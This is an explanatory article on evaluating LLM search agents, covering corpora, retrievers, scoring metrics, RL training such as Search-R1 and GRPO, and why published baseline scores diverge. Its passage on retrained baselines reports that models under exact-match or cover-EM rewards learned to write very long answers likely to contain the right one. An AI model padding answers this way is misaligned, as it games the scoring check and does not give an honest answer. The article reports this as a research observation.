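# Reproducible evaluation of search agents: corpora, test sets, retrievers and metrics

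## What a search agent is and what its score depends on

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by issuing search queries, reading the results and searching again if it needs to. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu et al., 2025) traces how it developed. A classical search engine returns a ranked list of documents for a person to read. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches once and adds the results to a language model's input, and the model writes an answer from them. In a search agent, the model also chooses when to search and what to search for, and it can use one result to write the next query. *A Survey of LLM-based Deep Search Agents* (Xi, Lin et al., 2025) names OpenAI's Deep Research and similar products from Google and Perplexity as the leading commercial examples.

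Researchers compare search agents by running them on questions with known answers and reporting the share they get right. That share depends not only on the model but also on which documents it could search, how the search engine ranked them, how many searches the program allowed, which questions were asked and what counted as a right answer. Papers often differ on several of these at once, so a higher published score does not by itself show that one agent is better than another.

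### The search loop

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, collected about 113,000 questions from crowd workers, most of which require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. One of them concerns Mother Love Bone, a rock band from Seattle. A member died shortly before the band's album *Apple* came out; which band had that member belonged to earlier? An agent might proceed like this:

1. The model writes a query, such as "Mother Love Bone member died before Apple".
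2. The search engine returns a ranked list of passages, with the article on Mother Love Bone at the top. It names the singer, Andrew Wood, and reports the death.
3. The model writes a second query, "Andrew Wood earlier band".
4. The search engine returns the article on *Return to Olympus*, the only album by a band called Malfunkshun, with Wood as its singer.
5. The model answers "Malfunkshun", and the program stops.

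A short program implements this. In the version published in *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the prompt tells the model to put each query between two markers. When the closing marker appears, the program stops the model, sends the query to the search engine, appends the results to the text so far and lets the model continue. Each turn uses one unit of an action budget. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts a line telling it to rethink, and that turn counts too. The loop ends when the model gives an answer or the budget runs out.

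A question that needs two pieces of evidence is a two-hop question, and any question that needs two or more is multi-hop. Andrew Wood is the "bridge entity" here because the agent has to find his name before it can search for the answer to the second half of the question. Other multi-hop questions compare two things, such as which of two basketball players played for more teams. A single-hop question, such as where the 8th Dalai Lama was born, needs only one passage.

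The number of hops can differ from the number of searches, though. The *Return to Olympus* article mentions both Mother Love Bone and Wood's death, so an agent could answer the question after one search if its first query happened to retrieve that article. Whether that happens depends on the documents and the search engine as much as on the model.

### Documents, passages and retrievers

The corpus is the collection of documents that the agent can search. If it contains nothing on Malfunkshun, even good searching will not help, and the model can only answer from what it learned in training.

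Many systems search passages instead of whole articles. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, cut English Wikipedia into 100-word blocks and put the article's title in front of each one. This collection is now known as Wiki-18. The position of the cuts and the inclusion of titles affect whether a passage can be understood on its own. In the Mother Love Bone article, for example, one sentence gives the name Andrew Wood and the next reports only that "Wood" died. If a cut fell between them, the second passage would give only his surname, and only the title would connect it to the right band.

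The retriever is the component that ranks the corpus for a query and returns the best k passages (the "top-k"). There are two main families:

- A lexical retriever matches words. It keeps an inverted index, which is a table from each word to the passages that contain it. BM25, the standard lexical formula, has one parameter for repeated terms and one for document length.
- A dense retriever compares vectors. An encoder, itself a neural network, turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings should end up with similar lists.

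Karpukhin and colleagues use one encoder for queries and another for passages, and define similarity as the dot product of the two vectors:

sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

The passage vector E_P(p) does not depend on the query, so the program can compute the vectors for the whole corpus in advance and store them in an index. At search time it encodes only the query and looks up the nearest passages.

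Their example of why this helps is a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, where the useful passage has the word "villain". A lexical retriever has little to match on, while a dense one can place the two expressions close together. But a lexical retriever can easily match a rare name such as "Malfunkshun", which a dense one may handle badly if the name seldom appeared in its encoder's training data.

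The last choice is how much of each result the model gets to read. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues return five documents per search and cut each to its first 512 tokens (words or parts of words). The model can then miss the answer even when the retriever finds the right document, because the answer may come after the cutoff. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) instead gives the model separate tools for searching, looking through the results and opening a document.

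### The score as a function

The prompt, the tools, the limits on turns or time and the handling of earlier text together make up the harness, the program around the model. With that term in place, one can write the score as

score = f(model, harness, corpus, retriever, questions, scoring rule, chance)

"Retriever" here includes the passage length, the encoder or formula, its settings and k. The list includes chance because a model's output varies from run to run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls one attempt at a task a "trial" and recommends running several because of this variation.

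A difference in scores between two papers measures the agents only if everything else that affects the score is the same and the difference is larger than chance would produce. Suppose one paper reports 40% with BM25 and three results per search, and another reports 50% with a dense retriever and ten results. The ten points could come from the agent, the retriever or the number of results. The second agent could even be worse, with a better retriever making up for it. Running the first agent with the second paper's retriever and ten results per search would show how much of the difference comes from the agent.

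The harness is hard to classify because it is partly a test condition and partly the thing being tested. Anthropic holds that an evaluation of "an agent" always evaluates the model and the harness together. *Harness-1* (2026) likewise runs two competing agents, Search-R1 and Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, in their own released harnesses, on the grounds that the harness is part of each method. This is reasonable for a claim about whole systems, but it does not support a claim that one model has learned to search better than another.

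*T-Search* (2026) shows how much evaluations usually control. All its agents search the same corpora with the same encoder, but their limits differ. One baseline, WebDancer, gets up to 50 model calls and ten results per query, Harness-1 gets 40 steps, and another baseline gets three results per search, with the whole batch cut to 500 tokens. A gap between these agents' scores could therefore come from the limits, though not from the corpus or the encoder.

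The question set needs the same care. Dataset builders normally divide their questions into a training split, a development split for choosing between versions of a system, and a test split for the final score. HotpotQA has two test splits of 7,405 questions each, for two tasks. In the first task, the system receives ten paragraphs, two of which contain the evidence. In the second, it has to find the evidence in the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. "Accuracy on HotpotQA" could refer to either task, but the second is much closer to what a search agent does.

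### The metrics on one example

Suppose an agent attempts the Mother Love Bone question four times. The reference answer is "Malfunkshun", and the dataset labels two documents as evidence, the articles on Mother Love Bone and *Return to Olympus*.

| Final answer | Evidence documents returned | Exact match | Token F1 | LLM judge | Evidence recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malfunkshun. | both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
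| the band Malfunkshun | Mother Love Bone only | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Malfunkshun, Andrew Wood's earlier band | *Return to Olympus* only | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pearl Jam | both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average** | | **25%** | **50%** | **75%** | **75%** |

Exact match (EM) gives a point if the answer is identical to a reference answer after normalisation. Question-answering papers still use the definition from *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension dataset. This definition ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and later evaluations also ignore case. The full stop in the first row therefore does not affect the score, but the extra word "band" in the second row reduces it to zero.

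Token F1, from the same source, gives partial credit for shared words:

P = shared words / words in the answer

R = shared words / words in the reference

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Removing the article from "the band Malfunkshun" leaves two words, one of them correct, so P = 1/2, R = 1 and F1 = 2/3. Word order does not matter. If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts.

Neither rule accounts for meaning. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) gives the example of "April 15th", which exact match marks wrong when the reference is "April 15". "April 15th" scores 1/2 on token F1, but so would the wrong answer "April 16".

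An LLM judge is a second language model that receives the question, the agent's response and the reference answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. LLM-judge accuracy is the share of responses it accepts. A judge that works as intended accepts the first three rows. According to Anthropic, string matching is cheap and reproducible but brittle, while model graders handle free wording but vary between runs and must be checked against human graders.

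Evidence recall is the fraction of a question's evidence documents that the agent's searches returned, so it doesn't depend on the agent's answer. The last row has perfect evidence recall and a wrong answer, so the agent's mistake was in reading the documents. (The *Return to Olympus* article does mention Pearl Jam, as the band of the musician who released the album.) Chen and colleagues also label as "gold" the evidence documents that contain the final answer. Here, only *Return to Olympus* would be gold.

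Papers differ, however, in which documents they count. Pi-Serini reports separate figures for documents that a search surfaced, documents the model previewed and documents it opened or cited. Harness-1 distinguishes everything the agent encountered from the final set it chose to keep. An agent that searches widely but selects badly will score well on the documents it encountered and poorly on the set it kept.

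In the second row, the agent never found the article on Malfunkshun's album but still named the band, presumably from memory. The control for this is closed-book accuracy, which is the same model's accuracy on the same questions without search. Roberts and colleagues introduced the term "closed-book question answering" by analogy with an exam for which students must memorise the material. If the model answers "Malfunkshun" without a search tool, its closed-book score on this question is 1, and a correct answer with search is no evidence that the search helped.

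Over a whole test set, the closed-book control gives a lower bound on how many questions the model answers correctly only with search. If a model gets 40 of 100 questions right closed-book and 60 with search, that number is at least 20. It may be higher, since poor search results can also lead the model to get questions wrong that it got right closed-book.

### Test collections

Researchers in information retrieval, the field that studies search engines, faced the comparison problem decades ago. In the 1960s, the librarian Cyril Cleverdon and colleagues at Cranfield in England tested ways of indexing documents, and their method had a more lasting influence than their findings. Ellen Voorhees describes it in the 2007 article *TREC*. The method uses a test collection, which consists of a fixed set of documents, a fixed set of information needs, and relevance judgments that record which documents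 are relevant to which need. The file of judgments is called "qrels". Anyone can later run a new system on the same collection and score it against the same judgments.

The original collection was small enough to judge completely. *Standard test collections*, a Stanford reference page, lists 1,398 abstracts and 225 queries, which make 314,550 query-abstract pairs. Complete judging became impossible with the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards institute NIST has run since 1992. TREC's standard collections generally hold between 800,000 and a million documents, and some later ones hold millions of web pages. Its judges read only a pool, typically the top 100 documents from each participating system, and the scoring treats everything outside the pool as irrelevant. Search-agent benchmarks have the same weakness, because an agent that finds a good document nobody labelled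 gets no credit for it in evidence recall.

The rule about equal arguments also applied to TREC. Its collections changed every year, so a rise in scores from one year to the next did not by itself show that systems had improved. The SMART group, which built one of the participating systems, solved this by keeping a frozen copy of each year's version of its system and running every version on every collection.

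Researchers use test collections to compare "the relative effectiveness of different retrieval approaches" (Voorhees, *The Philosophy of Information Retrieval Evaluation*). A score of 60% on one collection does not predict a score of 60% on another. Critics have called the method too artificial from the start. Voorhees (2019) replies in *The Evolution of Cranfield* that it succeeded largely because of its limitations, since ranking documents is close enough to real use to be informative and abstract enough to be inexpensive and widely applicable.

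A search agent writes its own queries, whereas a classical retrieval experiment gives every system the same query. Two agents with the same retriever and the same question will therefore get different documents. That difference is part of what the benchmark should measure, and it is visible only when the corpus and the retriever are fixed.

### Fixed corpora and the live web

Many search agents use a commercial search interface such as Google's, and benchmarks such as BrowseComp, a set of hard questions for web agents, assume that they will. Chen and colleagues object that this hides two things the score depends on, the corpus and the retriever. On the live web, pages appear, change and vanish, sometimes including pages that give away the benchmark's answers, and the search company can change its ranking without telling anyone. The same agent may therefore score differently on the same questions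 in March and in June, and nobody can repeat the March test under the same conditions.

A local corpus with a local retriever removes this problem and the fee for each search, but it is less realistic. The corpus is a small, frozen sample of text that someone had to select, and it lacks the interactive pages and multimedia of the real web. It is better for attributing a gain to an agent, but a company choosing a product for its staff would still want a test on the live web.

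Moving a web agent to a local corpus takes little work. *Harness-Search* (2026) changed only two of its web-based competitors' tools, making "search" query a local index and "visit" return the full text of a local document. But the agent may not perform at its best after the move, because a model trained with one retriever may have learned to write queries that suit it. Chen and colleagues list as an open question how well such habits carry over to another retriever.

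## Search-R1 and its successors: how the same method gets different scores

Papers on search agents often use Search-R1 as a baseline. Four of them report a HotpotQA score for the version built on Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a small open-weight language model from Alibaba. The scores are 31.2, 43.3, 52.6 and 72.8. All four papers use the name Search-R1, but the weights, search tool, test questions and scoring rule vary.

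### The shared training method

Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a question with the search loop, a program gives the final answer a reward of 1 or 0 by exact match, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded attempts more likely. This method needs no example searches for the model to imitate. The algorithm leaves the retrieved passages out when it calculates the adjustment, because the model did not write them. When they were included, average exact match over seven test sets fell from 43.1 to 34.3.

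Two training algorithms recur in this literature. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict the reward and reinforces attempts that beat the prediction. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without that network. It samples several attempts at the same question and compares each reward r_i with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

If one attempt in five is correct, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the correct attempt gets +2 and each of the others gets −0.5. If all five are correct or all five are wrong, the model has no difference to learn from.

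*R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) and *ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented much the same idea as Search-R1 in the same month, March 2025. R1-Searcher's training first rewards the model only for searching in the right format, then for the token F1 of its answer. ReSearch's training rewards token F1 from the start and gives a reward of 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format.

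Later papers changed the environment. *DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) trained its agent on the live web, and ASearcher, another 2025 agent, was trained the same way. *ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the search engine during training with a language model that makes up search results. Two 2026 papers put more weight on comparison. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) retrained four RL methods in one codebase. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built a web agent and tested it alongside six older ones.

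### What each paper fixed

Most of these papers draw on the same seven question sets. Natural Questions (NQ), TriviaQA and PopQA are mostly single-hop. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki), MuSiQue and Bamboogle are multi-hop, and Bamboogle has only 125 questions. In the table, "unstated" means the paper does not give the detail, while a dash means only that the table does not specify it. The ASearcher row follows Wan and colleagues' description.

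| Agent or study | Corpus and date | Encoder | Top-k | Training questions | Test questions | Metric | Baselines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search-R1, Jin and colleagues | Wikipedia, 2018 | E5, version unstated | 3 | NQ and HotpotQA, number unstated | all seven sets, sizes unstated | EM | rerun |
| R1-Searcher, Song and colleagues | Wikipedia, 2019 | BGE-large-en-v1.5 | unstated | 350, then 8,148, from HotpotQA and 2Wiki | four multi-hop sets, sizes unstated | cover EM; GPT-4o-mini judge | rerun or copied: unclear |
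| ReSearch, Chen, Li and colleagues | Wikipedia, December 2018 | E5-base-v2 | 5 | 19,938 from MuSiQue | HotpotQA 7,405; 2Wiki 12,576; MuSiQue 2,417; Bamboogle 125 | EM; GPT-4o-mini judge | rerun |
| ZeroSearch, Sun and colleagues | simulated in training, live Google in testing | none of its own | 5 | NQ and HotpotQA, number – | all seven sets, sizes – | EM | rerun; Search-R1 retrained |
| DeepResearcher, Zheng and colleagues | live web | none of its own | 10 | NQ, TriviaQA and multi-hop sets, number – | seven sets, sizes – | LLM judge | – |
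| ASearcher | live web in training, local and live in testing | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Wan and colleagues | live web | none of its own | – | 5,512 for the best agent | ten sets, 83 to 125 each | Gemini-2.5-Flash judge, 4 runs | rerun, search tool unstated |
| Zhao and colleagues | Wikipedia, 2018, original and repaired | unstated | unstated | 9,000 from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2Wiki | 1,000 from each of four sets; Bamboogle 125 | EM, mean of 4 samples | retrained |
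| *T-Search* | fixed corpora, dates – | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | varies by agent | about 20,000 synthetic, English and Russian | seven sets, including 324 and 395 questions in the new ones | evidence recall | rerun in adapted harnesses |

Cover EM, the metric in the R1-Searcher row, is looser than exact match because it only requires the reference answer to appear somewhere in the agent's answer.

Search-R1 and ReSearch have the most similar setups, with the same corpus and family of encoders, but one agent reads three passages per search and the other reads five. Jin and colleagues tested the effect of this number by training Search-R1 with one, three and five passages, which gave HotpotQA scores of 39.3, 43.3 and 39.4. They suggest that one passage too often misses the evidence and that five bring in too much irrelevant text.

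Readers will most often miss the subset sizes, though the decimals in the scores sometimes give a clue. In the ZeroSearch results, Bamboogle scores for prompted baselines, such as 14.4 and 30.4, correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 125. Scores for the RL-trained agents, such as 30.56 and 33.33, fit a set of 72 questions but not one of 125. If that reading is right, rows in the same column come from different sets of questions.

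### Search-R1 at 52.6 and at 72.8

The next table collects the Search-R1 scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Base. It includes a second version from the original paper, trained with GRPO instead of PPO.

| Source | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Weights | Search tool | Scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jin and colleagues, PPO | 43.3 | 19.6 | original | 2018 Wikipedia, E5, 3 passages | EM |
| Jin and colleagues, GRPO | 32.6 | 12.5 | original | the same | EM |
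| Sun and colleagues | 31.2 | 18.2 | retrained, F1 reward | Google, 5 results | EM |
| Zhao and colleagues | 52.6 | 25.2 | retrained, GRPO | local Wikipedia, encoder and top-k unstated | EM |
| Wan and colleagues | 72.8 | 61.0 | released, apparently | unstated | LLM judge |

Take the last two rows, which are 20 points apart on HotpotQA and 36 on MuSiQue. At least five conditions differ or may differ:

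- **Weights.** Zhao and colleagues trained a new model by the Search-R1 recipe. Wan and colleagues left out agents whose developers had not released 7B weights, so they presumably downloaded the original ones.
- **Training questions.** The new model practised on HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2Wiki. The original practised on NQ and HotpotQA, so MuSiQue was unfamiliar to it.
- **Documents.** The 52.6 probably comes from a repaired version of the 2018 Wikipedia collection, with supporting documents that the original lacks. The results table does not name its corpus, but its Qwen3-8B row is identical to an appendix row for the repaired one. For the 72.8, the search tool is unknown.
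- **Test questions.** One paper uses up to 1,000 questions per dataset. The other uses 125 from HotpotQA and 116 from MuSiQue, after Gemini-2.5-Pro had filtered out questions that it considered ambiguous, badly formed or wrongly answered. Only 83 of Bamboogle's 125 questions survived that filter.
- **Scoring rule.** The first paper requires an exact match. In the second, Gemini-2.5-Flash decides whether the answer is correct.

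The table alone is not enough to work out how much each of these five conditions contributes to the gap. With two options each, they make 32 combinations, and the papers report only two. Changing one condition at a time would help, but each condition's share could still depend on the order of the changes. For instance, scoring with a judge might add more points for an agent that reads web pages, if those pages lead it to word its answers more freely.

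ReSearch scored the same answers by exact match and with a judge, which gives a rough idea of how much the scoring rule matters. With the judge, the 7B base version's score rose from 40.6 to 60.3 on HotpotQA and from 21.7 to 32.2 on MuSiQue. A similar effect here would account for nearly all of the HotpotQA gap but less than a third of the MuSiQue gap, though this is a guess because the agent and judge were different.

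Scoring rules don't explain all the differences in the table. The GRPO version in the original paper and the one from Zhao and colleagues use the same base model, the same family of training algorithm and the same metric, but their HotpotQA scores differ by 20 points. Within the original paper, replacing PPO with GRPO lowers the score by 11 points. "Search-R1" is therefore a poor label for a baseline unless the paper also names the weights or the exact recipe.

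The ranking of agents can also change. Sun and colleagues put ZeroSearch slightly ahead of Search-R1, at 40.9 to 39.5 on average over the seven sets. Wan and colleagues, using an LLM judge, report 72.8 for Search-R1 and 13.8 for ZeroSearch on HotpotQA. ZeroSearch scored 32.0 in its own paper under exact match, which normally accepts fewer answers than an LLM judge, so the scoring method probably doesn't explain the drop. More likely, something in the rerun did not suit ZeroSearch, which was trained on made-up documents of about 30 words each. Longer search results or a different prompt could have lowered its score, but readers can't check because Wan and colleagues do not describe the search tool they gave the older agents.

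### Copied, rerun and retrained baselines

Researchers who want a baseline's score can copy the published number, run the released weights in their own environment, or retrain the method from scratch. Copying requires no new runs, but it mixes scores from different environments. When Sun and colleagues retrained Search-R1 and tested both it and ZeroSearch with Google, ZeroSearch scored less than a point higher on HotpotQA. Comparing ZeroSearch's 32.0 with Search-R1's published 43.3 would have made ZeroSearch look 11 points worse.

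Running the released weights lets all agents search the same documents, but it can still disadvantage a model trained with a different retriever or page format. Retraining avoids this, but the result then depends on how well the new team follows the original recipe, which teams often alter. Sun and colleagues trained every RL method with a token F1 reward, including Search-R1, which originally used exact match. They say they did this because exact match led the model to write very long answers that were more likely to include the right one. This is odd, since strict exact match gives such answers no reward. Song and colleagues saw the same behaviour under cover EM, where it makes sense because any answer containing the correct one is rewarded.

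The change of reward has a large effect on scores. Song and colleagues trained the same base model with an exact-match reward and with an F1 reward. On cover EM, the exact-match version averaged 39.7 over three test sets and the F1 version averaged 60.6. Most of the difference came from 2Wiki and Bamboogle, and the two versions were only about three points apart on HotpotQA.

The same method can get different scores even in similar environments. IRCoT is an older method that alternates between reasoning and searching, with no training. Jin and colleagues ran it with the instruction-tuned 7B Qwen2.5 model, 2018 Wikipedia and an E5 encoder, and so did Chen, Li and colleagues. It scored 13.3 exact match on HotpotQA in one paper and 30.3 in the other. The scores for simpler baselines were much closer, at 18.3 and 19.2 without any search and 29.9 and 31.9 with a single search. The corpus and the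 model are therefore unlikely to explain the 17-point gap. The number of passages (three or five) might explain some of it, but the implementation of IRCoT seems a more likely cause.

Search-R1 reports beating IRCoT on HotpotQA by 30 points, while ReSearch reports that its base version beats IRCoT by 10. Comparing these margins would suggest that Search-R1 is by far the greater advance, but the two agents' scores are close, at 43.3 and 40.6 respectively.

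The R1-Searcher paper does not make clear what its authors ran. It states that all baselines "adhere to the ReARTeR framework" and were evaluated with the FlashRAG toolkit. ReARTeR is itself the strongest baseline. Two of its Bamboogle scores, 43.8 and 48.4, cannot come from a single pass over 125 questions, because each question is worth 0.8 points and neither score is a multiple of 0.8. They may be averages over several runs or come from a different set of questions.

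### Where the shared parts came from

Search-R1 and ReSearch both search Wiki-18, the passages from Dense Passage Retrieval. R1-Searcher uses a later snapshot, from 2019, from KILT, a benchmark for tasks that require factual knowledge. The snapshot's 29 million passages have the same format as those in Wiki-18, but the agent is searching different documents.

FlashRAG is a toolkit of ready-made components for retrieval experiments. Chen, Li and colleagues used its 2018 passages, its index of precomputed E5 vectors, and its baseline implementations. Song and colleagues used the same toolkit with the KILT passages and a BGE encoder. Two papers can therefore both report using FlashRAG but use different corpora and encoders.

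The training code overlaps too. ReSearch and the four-method comparison by Zhao and colleagues both build on verl, an open-source RL library, and Search-R1 follows verl's version of GRPO.

These parts did not form a common protocol, partly because of timing. Search-R1, R1-Searcher and ReSearch appeared within weeks of one another, so none could have been the standard for the others. A corpus or toolkit also leaves many settings open. For example, a file of passages does not determine how many passages an agent reads, which questions to ask or how to score the answers.

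Authors filled these gaps with choices from whichever earlier papers were convenient, so each choice has a precedent but nearly all the combinations are new. Jin and colleagues followed one earlier paper in retrieving three passages per search and another in scoring by exact match. Song and colleagues took their metrics from ReARTeR. Sun and colleagues used Search-R1's prompt, training sets and metric, but a different search engine.

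Zhao and colleagues contrast search agents with coding and computer-use agents, which run inside a shared sandbox. The sandbox determines how an action takes effect, which leaves less room for variation. Search agents have no equivalent, since well-known benchmarks such as BrowseComp fix the questions but don't provide an environment in which to train and compare methods.

### Why authors chose different environments

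Cost is the most common reason given for avoiding web search. RL needs many attempts at every question, and Sun and colleagues put the total at up to hundreds of thousands of paid search requests. Song and colleagues chose a local index for speed and cost. Zhao and colleagues kept all of their training and test runs, about 100 in total, local because of the price of web search.

A simulated search engine also gives control over quality. In ZeroSearch, a word in the simulator's prompt decides whether it writes useful or noisy documents, and the prompt includes the correct answer to help it. The probability of noise at training step i of m is

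p_i = p_s + (b^(i/m) − 1) / (b − 1) × (p_e − p_s)

where p_s and p_e are the probabilities at the start and the end, and b is 4. Halfway through training, the noise has risen by a third of the planned amount, so most of the hardening comes late. No real search engine offers such a setting. The authors of *LiteResearcher* (2026) have a related motive. They regard the noise and instability of the real web as the main obstacle to training on a large scale, and they train in an isolated imitation of it.

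Zheng and colleagues argue against a fixed corpus because it assumes that all the necessary information is already in it, while in real research that information may be missing or out of date. Their agent receives ten results per search, each with a title, URL and short extract. A second agent reads the pages segment by segment and stops when a page looks unproductive. Training sent thousands of requests at once, so they built a cluster of 50 servers to handle them. They also stored search results and reused them for queries repeated within, for example, seven days. This caching is sensible, but it means that some of the "live" results could be days old, and another team would have to match this condition too.

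It is still unclear whether training on the live web produces better agents. Zheng and colleagues report gains of up to 7.2 points over RL agents trained on a local corpus. Wan and colleagues also report higher averages for agents trained on the live web, 56.6 to 66.8 against 50.9 for Search-R1, but those agents also differ in their training questions and tools. In a more controlled test, Sun and colleagues trained one agent with Google and another with the simulator, using the same questions and type of reward, and then tested both on Google. The agent trained with the simulator scored 1.4 points higher on average. That difference is too small to show that the simulator is better, but the result is evidence against the view that training requires real search.

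A less noticeable change is the use of newer encoders. Song and colleagues use BGE instead of E5 and give no reason. A test in *T-Search* shows that the choice can matter a good deal. Its agent returns a ranked list of text chunks and leaves the answer to another model. With the same weights and settings, the agent found 49.4% of the evidence using the smallest Qwen3 encoder, 56.0% using the largest, and 62.9% when a language model also reordered the results. A team that kept a 2022 encoder to make its scores comparable would be testing its agent with a weak search engine.

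### A rerun under one environment

*T-Search* also reran six existing agents, including Search-R1. The runs shared one encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, did not rerank results, and cut each result to 512 tokens. The seven question sets include BrowseComp-Plus and a Russian translation of it, and four are in Russian. Each agent kept its own harness in what the paper calls an "adapted" form. The runs therefore do not reproduce the original papers' settings, and their scores cannot be used to check the published ones.

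The metric is evidence recall, measured in two ways. T-Search and Harness-1 return a final list of at most ten chunks, so their score is the share of the evidence that appears in that list (Recall@10). Search-R1 and the other four agents write an answer instead, so their score is the share of the evidence that appears in anything their searches returned. The paper warns against comparing the two kinds of score directly.

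Search-R1 averages 14.1, far below Tongyi DeepResearch at 52.6 and three other web agents at 33 to 37. This is good evidence that Search-R1 transfers badly to hard questions over web pages, but weak evidence about whether its training method is worse than the others. The agent in this test has 32 billion parameters, a size that the original paper does not cover, and the method was developed in a much easier setting. Jin and colleagues allowed four actions per question and three Wikipedia passages per search, so their agent could see at most twelve passages. BrowseComp-Plus questions need far longer searches, and the original training included no Russian.

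Two comparisons in the same results are cleaner. WebDancer and WebShaper, two web agents of the same size, run with the same inference recipe, corpora, encoder and metric. They average 33.2 and 33.0, so any difference between them is too small to detect here. T-Search scores 56.0, and the model it was trained from scores 41.5 in the same harness. This 14.5-point gain comes from the training, although part of what the model learned may be how to use this particular harness.

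Retraining methods in one environment supports stronger claims about them, but a single setting can still decide their ranking. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way with four RL methods, using two formats for the search command. Search-R1 ranked first, at 49.5, with the format the model already knew from its earlier training, but last, at 42.4, with the original Search-R1 format.

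## The 2018 Wikipedia corpus and its missing documents

Many search-agent papers use Wiki-18, but the corpus lacks much of the evidence for the questions in their datasets. In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues looked up every document labelled as evidence for the training and validation questions in HotpotQA, 2Wiki and MuSiQue, and found that 295,331 of them are not in Wiki-18. Evidence was missing for 3,321 (37%) of the 9,000 questions they had drawn from the three datasets for training.

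### Where the gap comes from

Karpukhin and colleagues made the corpus from the English Wikipedia of 20 December 2018. Their cleaning code removed tables, infoboxes, lists and disambiguation pages, and the remaining text came to 21,015,324 passages. HotpotQA's evidence comes from an older copy, dated October 2017. An article that editors deleted, renamed or merged in the fourteen months between could therefore be in the 2017 copy but not the 2018 one. Zhao and colleagues do not break the missing documents down by cause or state whether they matched titles or text. The matching method matters because a text match would count an article as missing even if someone had only reworded its opening.

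Karpukhin and colleagues had already encountered a version of this problem when they tried to match each labelled passage in Natural Questions to a passage in their own corpus. If the match failed, because of a different Wikipedia version or different processing, they dropped the question. This removed about a quarter of the training questions, leaving 58,880 of 79,168. But they filtered only their retriever's training data, so a team that downloads the passages today does not benefit from that filter.

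Wiki-18 is still in use. *Dr-DCI* (2026) tests an agent that copies a few hundred documents at a time into a workspace and searches them there. The agent scores 29 out of 50 (58%) on 2Wiki, below its average of 63% on Wiki-18. A reader can't tell whether the agent is weak on 2Wiki or the documents are missing without knowing how many of those 50 questions have their evidence in the corpus.

### How missing evidence produces false rewards

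The four RL methods that Zhao and colleagues compared all use GRPO and differ mainly in how they assign credit for a correct answer:

- Search-R1 gives the whole attempt a single reward for an exact match.
- GiGPO also compares individual steps that different attempts took from similar situations.
- IGPO also rewards each turn for making the reference answer more probable.
- Tree-GRPO lets attempts branch off from a shared beginning and compares the branches.

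In IGPO, the reward for turn t is

r_t = log p_t(answer) − log p_(t−1)(answer)

where p_t is the probability that the model gives to the reference answer at that turn.

In the default setup, Qwen3-8B goes through the 9,000 questions once, attempting each question eight times with at most four search turns per attempt. The average exact-match score weights all 4,125 test questions equally, so Bamboogle accounts for only 3% of the weight.

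Questions without evidence in the corpus can still affect training. GRPO learns from a question only when its eight attempts include both right and wrong answers. When the Search-R1 method trained a model on Wiki-18, 866 of the 3,321 questions without evidence had such mixed results, nearly 10% of the training set. The model failed all eight attempts on 1,624 of the others and answered correctly every time on the remaining 831.

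Suppose two of the eight attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The algorithm makes everything the model wrote in the two correct attempts more likely, including queries that could not have found the missing document and the guess that followed them. It makes wrong attempts less likely, even those with better queries. This trains the model to guess from memory, although the reward was meant to train it to search.

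The other methods had similar numbers of mixed groups: 890 for GiGPO, 859 for Tree-GRPO and 698 for IGPO. The IGPO figure probably understates the problem, because IGPO also rewards individual turns and so can learn from a group in which every answer is wrong.

Zhao and colleagues go too far in calling these 3,321 questions "inherently unanswerable" with Wiki-18, because another passage among the 21 million may contain the same fact as a labelled document. Some correct answers will also be lucky guesses. HotpotQA includes yes/no questions, and a model that answered one by tossing a coin would produce a mixed group 254 times out of 256. A closed-book run on the same questions would help to separate memory and luck from successful searches, but Zhao and colleagues do not report one.

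### Wiki-fixed

The team added all the missing documents to the corpus and named the result Wiki-fixed. They trained each method separately on each corpus, then tested all eight resulting models on both.

| Method | Trained on Wiki-18, tested on Wiki-18 | Trained on Wiki-fixed, tested on Wiki-18 | Trained on Wiki-18, tested on Wiki-fixed | Trained on Wiki-fixed, tested on Wiki-fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
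| Search-R1 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 43.7 | 49.5 |
| GiGPO | 36.9 | 37.8 | 44.1 | 47.2 |
| IGPO | 36.4 | 40.5 | 43.7 | 49.1 |
| Tree-GRPO | 35.8 | 35.6 | 42.6 | 44.6 |

Training on the repaired corpus adds 2 to 6 points when the test also uses that corpus. When the test uses the original corpus, the gain is smaller, at about 4 points for Search-R1 and IGPO, 1 for GiGPO and nothing for Tree-GRPO.

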